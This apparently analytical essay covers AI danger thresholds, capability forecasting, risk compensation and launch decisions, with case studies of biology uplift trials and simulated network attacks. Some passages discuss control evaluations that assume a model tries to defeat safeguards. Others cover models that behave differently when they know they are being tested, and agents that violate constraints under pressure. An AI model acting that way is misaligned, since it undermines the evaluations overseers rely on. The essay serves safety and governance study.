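In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, lists multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation as examples. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness might come from how researchers scored the models. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right half the time produces a correct answer about 0.1% of the time (0.5<sup>10</sup>). At 80% per part it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then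 rises sharply.

This explains many jumps but perhaps not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a response by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their *loss*, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, ability appeared only once loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used a gradual score.

More recent work suggests that some jumps are real but depend partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small language model, randomly reset part of it 80 times, and retrained every copy on the same material, a tenth of which was multiple-choice questions. The copies split into two groups. One scored close to zero because it never learned to answer in the right format, while the other scored 25% or more, at least as good as guessing among four options. The copies still split this way when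 scored on a gradual measure. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a model three times the size, all the copies learned the format.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The ability to do a simple repetition task appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times during training. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and some of the smaller models never learned it. These models are tiny by current standards, so it isn't clear how much of this applies to frontier models. If it does apply, researchers could forecast the chance that a model of a given size has an ability, because that chance rises gradually with size. But a company training one enormous model would still not know in advance whether that model would have the ability.

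For safety, it doesn't matter much whether a jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring if the real harm is all-or-nothing too. A weapon that needs ten correct steps doesn't work with nine. Schaeffer's point is still useful because it gives testers a reason to measure each step. A developer that sees a model getting steadily better at each one has a warning long before the model can do all ten. The warning fails if nobody has thought of one of the steps, or if the last missing ability arrives all at once.

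Forecasts of ordinary test scores are now fairly good in some conditions and poor in others. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites the DataDecide experiment, in which measures that change gradually made several standard tests more than 80% predictable from models that used 0.01% of the target model's computation. The experiment was a controlled comparison of training data, and the tests covered areas such as general knowledge and simple programming. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task scores closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

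Forecasts are very uncertain for abilities closer to the dangerous ones. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) estimated when models would solve 90% of the Cybench hacking challenges. The best guess was December 2026 with strong elicitation and June 2027 with ordinary elicitation. Even with strong elicitation, the 95% interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029.

Trends also change while people are relying on them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that its estimate of the doubling time for cyber horizons fell from eight months to 4.7 within a few months, and that two new models then beat both trends. A later version of one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, then completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A developer that tested only the earlier version would have missed this.

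Forecasting is harder for outsiders than for developers. Costa (2026) examined the public record for 62 AI systems in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and found only seven with both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. None of the closed 2026 models in his sample had a public computation estimate. Developers know their own figures, so they could make forecasts that a regulator currently can't check.

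The obvious response to sudden jumps in capability is to test more often, including new versions of the same model. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but studies of whether a model helps people do harm can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past studies to work out how ordinary test scores relate to the help people get from a model. Researchers would then estimate each new model's risk from its scores and save human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. This would give quicker warnings, but the relationship would be based on older models and might not hold for a new model with an ability they all lacked.

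### The danger may lie in what a model tends to do

So far the danger has mostly come from people misusing a model. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could also do harm by itself. Two models could therefore score the same on every capability test, yet one could be much more dangerous because of how it uses its abilities.

This matters less while models are weak. A model that can't carry out a sabotage plan is fairly safe whatever it tends to do, and companies have relied on that. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR says that once models get stronger, companies have to argue that a model can't do dangerous things while people are watching it closely, rather than that it can't do them at all. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on such safeguards, expected arguments from inability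 to fail within a year.

To forecast the danger from misalignment, researchers would want something like the scaling laws they have for capability. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has said that no scaling law yet shows misalignment getting predictably worse as models improve. He meant this as a reason for some optimism, since he thinks models are getting better at research faster than they are becoming misaligned. But without such a law, nobody can calculate the capability level at which misalignment would become unmanageable.

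Experiments haven't settled even whether larger models behave better or worse. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) tested models of six sizes and found that repeatedly training them on their own outputs, which is a special kind of training, increased misalignment more in the larger ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) pressured models to meet performance targets and found that the larger model behaved worse in one family and better in another. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models fail in a consistent direction or erratically. Failures became more erratic as models reasoned for longer, but the effect of model size depended on the experiment.

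Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sets out what such a law might look like. For each type of risk, let *B* be the work needed to keep a model of capability *N* at a fixed level of safety:

*B*(*N*) = *aN*<sup>*α*</sup>

If the resources for this work grow in proportion to *N*, safety gets easier when *α* is below 1 and falls behind when it is above 1. Canale proves that the risk with the largest exponent decides what happens in the long run, and that measurements on small models can be too optimistic. Suppose two sources of work add up to *B* = 100*N*<sup>0.8</sup> + *N*<sup>1.2</sup>. At *N* = 1, the first term is a hundred times the second, and a researcher would measure an exponent of about 0.8. The terms become equal at *N* = 100,000, and beyond that point the work grows faster than the resources, though small models would have given little sign of this. Canale reports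 some first measurements but does not say which case applies to current frontier models, so Kwa's remark still broadly holds.

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by assuming the worst about its model's aims. In a *control evaluation*, testers suppose that the model is trying to defeat the safeguards and check whether it could. The developer can then look for a capability threshold, the level at which a hostile model would get past the safeguards, without knowing whether its own model is hostile. Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests, which were still rudimentary. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

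### How much precision is lost

The objections about missed abilities, shifting lines and sudden jumps show that estimates of a danger threshold will be rough, but not that they are useless. Costa himself concludes that forecasting is possible, provided people treat a forecast date as a claim about particular measurements. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also reports that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

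The objections are strongest on the safety margin, which has to be wide when the estimate is rough. The 2-hour and 14-hour horizons AISI found are about 2.8 doublings apart. At one doubling every 4.7 months, models would need about 13 months to make up that difference without a bigger token budget. A developer that used the small budget and wanted a margin to cover the error would have to stop about a year early, which would be hard for a company whose lead is a few months. Much of this error is cheap to remove. In AISI's study with Irregular, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, although a full evaluation needs many attempts. The errors from undiscovered techniques and sudden jumps are harder to allow for, because nobody knows how large they are.

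Misalignment is a more serious problem for the method, because even a perfect measurement of capability wouldn't show what a model will choose to do. It could show when a developer can no longer rely on the model being too weak to cause harm. That is useful because from then on, the safeguards have to work against a model that may be trying to evade them.

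## The case that better information can make a risky launch more likely

Estimates of danger are rough but will probably improve. A better estimate may lead a developer to hold back a system it would otherwise have launched, but a reassuring test result may also lead it to launch a system it would otherwise have held back. Some of those reassuring results will be false passes. In Bostrom's model, a run of passed tests brings the launch forward, which he counts as a benefit, though people outside the developer might not.

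### Why safety work can reassure

*Risk compensation* means taking more risks because you feel safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) gives a short history of the idea. In 1975 Sam Peltzman linked seatbelt laws to more aggressive driving, which cancelled part of the laws' benefit. Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 and proposed that people have a target level of risk and respond to a safety device by taking more risks until they return to it. In 2004 Hagel and Meeuwisse reported rougher play in youth ice hockey after helmets became compulsory.

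With AI, the people who decide to take the extra risk bear only a small part of it. A driver who speeds up because he is wearing a seatbelt at least risks his own life, but a company that launches a dangerous system endangers everyone.

Safety research can also hide a problem from the people deciding whether to launch. An AI agent that sometimes deletes its customers' files won't sell, which leaves the company with less money and less reason to build a stronger one. If researchers fix the fault, the company can sell the agent and build a stronger one. Whether that is bad depends largely on how AI systems fail. If failures come in degrees, each improvement makes the eventual launch a bit less harmful. If a system is either safe or catastrophic, partial progress may make it look much safer while hardly changing the chance of catastrophe. A long period without accidents would add to the false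 confidence.

Wei Dai (2025) makes a more general version of this argument in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A safety problem is *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. Dai thinks they are unlikely to allow a launch while a legible problem remains open, but may well allow one despite problems they can't see. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the launch forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Suppose a system has one flaw that everybody knows about and a second that only a few researchers understand, and the second has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the system is launched. Fixing the first flaw could lead the company to launch a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

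Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. This supports threshold research, much of which does that. For example, a test of whether a model can help with bioweapons gives a company's board a specific result to consider instead of a vague worry. But if the model passes, the board has one fewer visible reason to delay the launch.

Several readers doubted that leaders wait for visible problems to be solved before launching. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. If these readers are right, solving visible problems won't bring launches forward much, because those problems weren't delaying launches. Dai also considers an objection he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that work on visible problems may build the knowledge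 needed to solve the hidden ones.

Andrew Critch (2024) argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that when researchers get better at making AI do what people want, companies almost immediately use the advance to ship products faster. He also says nobody can tell whether a technical advance will make humanity safer without considering who will use it and how. One reader agreed with most of this but made an exception for tests of dangerous capabilities and alarming demonstrations, because these help people understand the risk and don't make the product better. That exception is reasonable when a model fails the test, but a passing result can help a company sell the model.

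### When waiting has its own dangers

Reassurance matters most if the people deciding accept more risk than everyone else would. Suppose safety work lowers the chance that launching a superintelligent system ends in catastrophe by 10% a year. Meanwhile the world faces other dangers, such as nuclear war, which a safe superintelligent system would remove. Let *q* be the current chance that a launch is catastrophic and *b* the yearly chance of disaster from those other dangers. Another year of waiting gains about 0.1*q* in safety and loses about *b*(1 − *q*), so the two balance when

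*q* = *b* / (*b* + 0.1)

If *b* is 0.1%, it is best to launch when *q* has fallen to about 1%. But a government that fears losing a war might put the yearly danger to itself at 1%, and it would then launch when *q* has fallen to about 9%.

Now suppose a new safety technique cuts *q* from 15% to 5%. The government launches immediately, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait for 1%. Without the technique, the government would have waited about five years for *q* to fall to 9% and then launched, so the technique made the launch both earlier and safer. The technique made things worse only if something in those five years, such as a treaty or a change of government, would have prevented the launch or delayed it until *q* was below 5%.

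### The safety-performance tradeoff

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* begins with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy a few years later are just as risky as before.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes an app that runs a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, each level of safety limits how capable a company's system can be, so a company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, provided it avoids a disaster. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer. The company can then keep its performance the same and be safer, or build something more capable at the old level of risk. Competition pushes it towards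 the second choice and can wipe out the whole safety gain.

A stripped-down example, with no rivals in it, shows how this can happen. A company chooses a performance level *x*. The chance of disaster is *cx*, where better safety techniques make *c* smaller. The company earns *x* if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one, so its expected earnings are

*x*(1 − *cx*)

These are highest when *x* = 1/(2*c*). The chance of disaster is then *c* × 1/(2*c*), which is 50% whatever the value of *c*. If *c* is 0.1, the company chooses a performance of 5. If researchers halve *c*, it chooses 10, and the chance of disaster is still 50%.

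But suppose nobody yet knows how to build a system with performance above 10. If researchers halve *c* again, the company would like to raise performance to 20 but can't, so the system stays at 10 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the *performance boundary*. Companies at the boundary can't trade further safety gains for performance, so those gains reduce the risk.

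Safety research may therefore do the most good when companies don't care about safety, because they are already going as fast as they can. If companies are fairly careful, a small improvement may just encourage them to compensate by being less careful, and only the largest improvements are sure to help. The model leaves out cases where a safety technique also helps companies build more capable systems, and Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that this would bring back some of the compensation.

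The model gives much less support to the claim that safety research increases the total risk. The research can have that effect in some versions of the model, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers that result highly unlikely to apply in practice. Usually the research just does less good than people hoped.

### A launch decision with and without a test

Trager's model is about research that makes systems safer, whereas a test changes only what the developer knows. The following example uses invented numbers to show when that knowledge helps.

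A developer has a finished system with a 30% chance of being beyond the danger threshold. Launching it is worth 1 to the developer if it is safe and costs 4 if it is dangerous. Holding it back costs *d*, which is larger when rivals are close behind. If *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous, a launch is worth (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 1 − 5*p*, on average. Holding back is worth −*d*. The developer therefore launches if

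*p* < (1 + *d*) / 5

The developer can also run a test that passes 20% of dangerous systems and fails 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 such systems, 30 are dangerous, and 6 of those pass. Of the 70 safe ones, 63 pass. So 69 systems pass, and a system that passes has a 6/69 chance of being dangerous, or about 9%. The other 31 fail, and 24 of them are dangerous, or about 77%.

| Cost of holding back (*d*) | Launches if the chance of danger is below | Without a test | After a pass | After a fail | Chance of a risky launch |
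|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Holds | Launches | Holds | Rises from 0 to 6% |
| 1 | 40% | Launches | Launches | Holds | Falls from 30% to 6% |
| 3 | 80% | Launches | Launches | Launches | Stays at 30% |

Without a test, the developer won't launch a system with a 30% chance of being dangerous if it loses nothing by holding back. A pass lowers that chance enough for the developer to launch, which leads to 6 risky launches for every 100 such systems. If the developer loses 1 by holding back, it would launch without the test, and a fail stops it. If it loses 3, it launches even a system that is probably dangerous, so the test makes no difference.

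This test makes a risky launch more likely when *d* is below 0.5 and less likely when *d* is between 0.5 and about 2.9. At higher values, it has no effect. The test's effect on safety therefore depends on how much the developer would lose by waiting.

Mediocre tests are the worst for safety because they are just accurate enough for a pass to persuade a developer to launch. Suppose the developer loses nothing by holding back, and the test passes half of all dangerous systems. After a pass, the chance of danger is about 19%, just low enough for the developer to launch, and the chance of a risky launch is 15%. If the test passed 60% of dangerous systems, the chance of danger after a pass would be 22%, and the developer would hold the system back even if it passed.

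### Good for the developer, bad for everyone else

Launching after a pass makes sense for the developer. If holding back has a payoff of zero, the developer expects to gain 0.63 from safe launches and lose 0.24 from dangerous ones, so the test is worth 0.39 to it. In general, a decision-maker who is free to ignore accurate information can't expect to be worse off for having it, so if the test does harm, it harms other people.

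Suppose a safe launch is also worth 1 to the rest of the world. The rest of the world then gains from the test on average as long as it loses less than 10.5 from a dangerous launch, since 0.63/0.06 = 10.5. If it loses 100 from a dangerous launch, the test leaves it worse off by 5.37 on average (6 − 0.63). A developer that would lose 100 itself would launch only if the chance of danger was below about 1%, and no result of this test could bring the chance that low.

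Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the term *hazard externality* for a similar gap, in which a laboratory that speeds up gets the benefits of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds. Even a deal that was best for the laboratories as a group would not account for losses to everyone else. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan accepts that audits can lower the risk by improving safety work, but in the model they don't slow anyone down, because each company still gains just as much from going faster.

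The regulator and the developer conflict mostly over how to respond to good news. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator overseeing a developer that learns about its technology as it goes. They point out that the two can disagree under uncertainty even if they would agree once all the facts were known, because they differ in their attitude to risk or because the developer doesn't bear all the harm. Their solution combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on how much of it the developer may do. Below the limit, more research brings no more tax, so the developer can respond to what it learns. The regulator wants the developer to stop whenever it becomes pessimistic enough to do so, and the limit prevents it from going too far if it becomes optimistic.

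But a fixed limit can become outdated. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) proposes a cap on how quickly a developer may scale up a technology, with the cap changing as evidence comes in. Some of that evidence comes from waiting, but some comes only from wider use, which could irreversibly scale up a dangerous technology. Under an adaptive cap, favorable evidence can still speed up a launch, but the regulator decides by how much.

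### Choosing a test that reassures

A developer's own staff usually decide how to test a system, and some of them want to launch it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow describe a similar situation, in which a judge will convict a defendant only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without evidence she always acquits. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly.

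A perfect investigation would lead to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who aren't. Each of those 60 is then exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is enough for the judge to convict them all, even though she knows exactly how the investigation works.

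The same trick works on a company's board. Suppose the board will launch a system only if the chance of danger is no more than 20%, and the product team chooses the test. If the team wants as many launches as possible, its best choice is a test that passes every safe system and seven in twelve dangerous ones. Out of 100 systems with a 30% chance of danger, 87.5 pass on average, and 17.5 of those are dangerous, which is 20%. The board launches all that pass. Without a test it would have launched none, and with a perfect test it would have launched only the 70 safe ones.

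A dangerous system is more likely to pass a test that doesn't draw out its full capabilities. A busy team may weaken a test this way without intending to, if it stops looking for better prompts once the result is good enough. An outside tester with no stake in the launch would help, and so would a rule that sets the method before anyone sees the results.

### A smaller safety margin

Better information can also shrink the safety margin. Suppose a developer estimates that the danger threshold is at 100 on some capability scale, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10. It accepts a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. Because 5% of errors are more than 1.645 standard deviations too high, the developer stays about 16 points below its estimate and launches systems up to 84.

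Then new research halves the standard deviation to 5. The developer now needs a margin of only about 8 points to keep the same 5% risk, so it launches systems up to 92. That limit is 8 points higher than before, but the chance of crossing the threshold has not changed. The research may still be worthwhile, because more capable systems can do more good. Systems that did cross the threshold would also tend to exceed it by less, about 2 points on average instead of 4.

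The developer could have used the research to lower its risk instead. If it had stayed at 84, its chance of crossing the threshold would have fallen from 5% to about 0.05%. If it had moved only halfway, to 88, the chance would have been about 0.8%, which is still most of the safety benefit.

The risk is higher if the developer wrongly believes its estimate has become more accurate. Suppose it believes the standard deviation is 5 when it is really 10. With a margin of 8 points, the chance of crossing the threshold is then about 21%. This mistake is realistic, given how much AISI's estimates of hacking ability rose with a larger token limit. If a developer measures very precisely but sets the token limit too low, its results will agree with each other but underestimate the model's ability.

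A regulator can face the same choice. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a regulator that limits the monthly chance of catastrophe without knowing how much protection safety research will provide, so it has to plan for the worst case it can't rule out. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a policy that works even if safety research is little more productive than the minimum needed gives up 13% of the value that customers would get from AI over five years. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, the policy with the smallest loss, among the kind Gan studies, would give up 4.1%. Better evidence therefore reduces the loss to customers while the limit on risk stays the same. If a rule fixed the development dates instead, more productive safety research would lower the risk.

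A safety policy that limits risk to 5% will sound more scientific than one that keeps capability 16 points below the estimated danger threshold, but it lets the developer use every improvement in measurement to launch a more capable system at the same risk. If the policy fixes the margin instead, better measurement makes the launch safer.

### Warnings also stop launches

The most direct reply to this argument is that a test can also prevent risky launches. In the worked example, the test adds 6 risky launches per 100 systems among developers who would otherwise have held back, and prevents 24 per 100 among those who would otherwise have launched but listen to a warning. It therefore increases the total only if there are more than four developers of the first kind for every one of the second. If the test passed only 5% of dangerous systems, the ratio would have to be more than nineteen to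 one.

Frontier companies regularly release new models, so most are unlikely to hold back by default. A company might still hold back one especially alarming system, but the chance of a risky launch without the test is zero only if the company would never have launched that system. If it would have launched a year later anyway, the test may only have brought a risky launch forward, or may even have prevented one.

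*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)* argues that without regulation, cautious laboratories respond to safety research by adding safeguards and slowing down, while reckless ones ignore it and take the lead. The most advanced system then belongs to a less careful developer than before. This can happen even if the research reassures no company. The essay describes the premise that cautious laboratories develop more slowly as its weakest, and proposes making the safeguards compulsory.

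### Whether concrete evidence makes developers more cautious

A developer might tolerate less risk once the danger becomes concrete. A 30% chance of "severe harm" may be harder to accept for someone who has read a transcript of the model guiding a tester through the steps of an attack than for someone who has only seen the number in a spreadsheet.

In the worked example, a small change of this kind can cut the chance of a risky launch from 30% to 6%. When the loss from holding back is 3, the developer launches after a fail because the chance of danger, 77%, is just below its limit of 80%. If it concludes from the transcript that the loss from a dangerous launch would be 5 instead of 4, its limit falls to 67% and it holds the system back.

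It takes much more to undo the effect of a reassuring result. If holding back has no downside, the developer would refuse to launch after a pass only if it believed that the loss from a dangerous launch was greater than 10.5. A pass is also unlikely to produce a frightening transcript. Concrete evidence is therefore most useful when a developer would otherwise ignore a warning.

Competition can make developers less cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster but riskier, and falling behind made participants more likely to choose it. People who might cause a real catastrophe may be more careful than players in a game. But the participants bore the added risk themselves, which should have made them more cautious than a company that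 passes most of the risk to others.

### Finding the threshold and raising it

Better safeguards and better tests affect launches differently, though critics of safety research often treat them as the same thing. Better safeguards raise the danger threshold by making some otherwise dangerous systems safe to launch. A test only helps the developer see whether a system is above or below that threshold.

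Suppose researchers develop safeguards that make half of the dangerous systems in the worked example safe. The chance that a system is dangerous falls from 30% to 15%, and everything else stays the same.

| What the developer has | Chance of a risky launch, *d* = 0 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| The test | 6% | 6% | 30% |
| The safeguards | 15% | 15% | 15% |
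| Both | 3% | 3% | 15% |

The safeguards help even when the developer loses 3 by holding back and ignores every warning, because they make the systems themselves less dangerous, which the test can't do. But when the developer loses nothing by holding back, safeguards alone are more harmful than the test alone. They lower the chance of danger to 15%, which is low enough that the developer launches every system, including those the safeguards didn't fix.

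Adding the test to the safeguards catches most of those systems, unless the developer would lose so much by waiting that it launches whatever the result. In that case, a better test won't help, but safeguards will, as will anything that reduces the losses from waiting.

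## How closely tests have located thresholds in biology, cyber and AI research

No developer knows how often dangerous systems pass its real tests, because measuring this would require a set of systems that everyone already agreed were dangerous, and nobody has one. But most published results include error bars, or enough data to calculate them, and these show how much uncertainty about the danger remains.

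### Novices in a biology laboratory

Policy thresholds for biology mostly concern how much a model helps a person with little training. Anthropic's threshold, as quoted in *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, an essay on AI "red lines", applies to models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold is similar. The most direct safe test is to give novices a laboratory, harmless tasks and a model, and see how well they do.

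*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group of 76 who could use the internet but not AI, and a group of 77 who could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

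The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

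Only nine people finished, so we can learn very little from the main comparison. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have somewhat lowered these novices' success rate or more than doubled it. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little.

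The trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. By a standard rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 250 people in each group. That is more than three times as many as took part, and each person would need eight weeks in a laboratory.

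Karnofsky suggested a tripwire of a 10% chance that a novice with AI help could produce and release a weapon. Four successes out of 77 give a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 12.8%. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the novices' chance of success was above or below 10%, even on these harmless tasks, which didn't include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

There is also no agreement on how much help is too much. The trial would be quite reassuring about mid-2025 models if the danger threshold were a threefold increase in novices' success, but it would provide almost no evidence either way if the threshold were a 1.5-fold increase.

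Expert judgement did no better, overestimating both the novices' completion rates and how much AI would raise them. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Biologists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%.

Written tests also gave more alarming results than the trial. CSIS compares the trial with a study reported by AISI, in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Much of that advantage seems to disappear in the laboratory. In the trial, models often gave wrong answers that novices couldn't recognise as wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

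The trial does not show that current models are safe, because developers had already released models stronger than those tested by the time it was published in February 2026, six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, because users will learn to get more help from models and other people will build better tools around them.

### Why "cannot rule out" became a common finding

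A written biology test can rule out danger only while models fail it. Once they pass, the developer needs a harder test. The next step is a laboratory trial, which takes months and gives an estimate with a wide uncertainty interval. In the meantime, the developer has no good evidence either way about whether its model is dangerous.

OpenAI applied its "High" biology safeguards to a launch while saying it had no definitive evidence that the models could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* quotes this as a sign of how unclear the thresholds are. The decision can also be seen as cautious, since the company put the safeguards in place without waiting for proof.

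Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's safety tests, acknowledged that the model had "saturated" most of the company's automated tests of autonomy, so they were no longer useful evidence for ruling out the next safety level. The card also reported a biology trial. One reader of the essay thought the trial had used the same method as for the previous model, and that the method was out of date because trained biologists would by then be using Anthropic's agent tools, which can carry out long tasks, instead of an ordinary chatbot.

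A "cannot rule out" verdict depends on the tests as well as the model. A model barely more capable than its predecessor can get this verdict if the tests have become too easy, and so can a model far past the danger threshold. The verdict is a good reason to add safeguards, but a developer can't tell from it how strong those safeguards need to be.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Cyber tests can come much closer to the real harm, because the whole attack takes place on computers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

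Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

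Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes and about 26% to 88% for six, so nobody could confidently rank the models on these numbers alone. But one success is enough to show that a model can complete the task, and an attacker who can keep trying may not need a high success rate.

The greater uncertainty is how models would perform against defended targets. The simulated network had no defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns well-protected systems, so a model that completes "The Last Ones" could be just short of that threshold or far from it.

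The Critical threshold also combines two abilities, finding unknown flaws and working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found strong evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but every available benchmark for finding them in source code was already too easy. The number of serious flaws that organisations published rose after Mythos Preview came out, and in May it was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

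A later test came closer to OpenAI's wording. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on real, current software and hardware with no flaws planted in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 15% of the medium ones, while Astra succeeded on 63% and 30%. These results are good evidence that capability rose sharply, but they still don't show what share of well-protected systems Astra could break into.

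### Did the cyber trend give warning?

The trend showed that dangerous hacking ability was coming, but it was badly wrong about when. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

The February estimate had looked fairly solid, because leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this only tests whether one odd model has distorted the trend, so it can't show whether the next model will depart from it.

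By a rough calculation, a forecast of when models would complete eight-hour cyber tasks could have been more than a year too late. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings. If task length doubled every eight months, models would reach eight hours around the end of 2028. If it doubled every 4.7 months, they would reach eight hours in August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, under the same token limit.

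This exaggerates the error if Sonnet 4.5 was already below the trend. Epoch AI's estimate is probably fairer, because it combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It puts the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Seven months is a long time for a company that leads its rivals by a few months at most. A developer that had timed its safeguards to the trend would not have had them ready when the model arrived. It also couldn't have avoided the problem by declining to train models for hacking, because AISI sees these abilities increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

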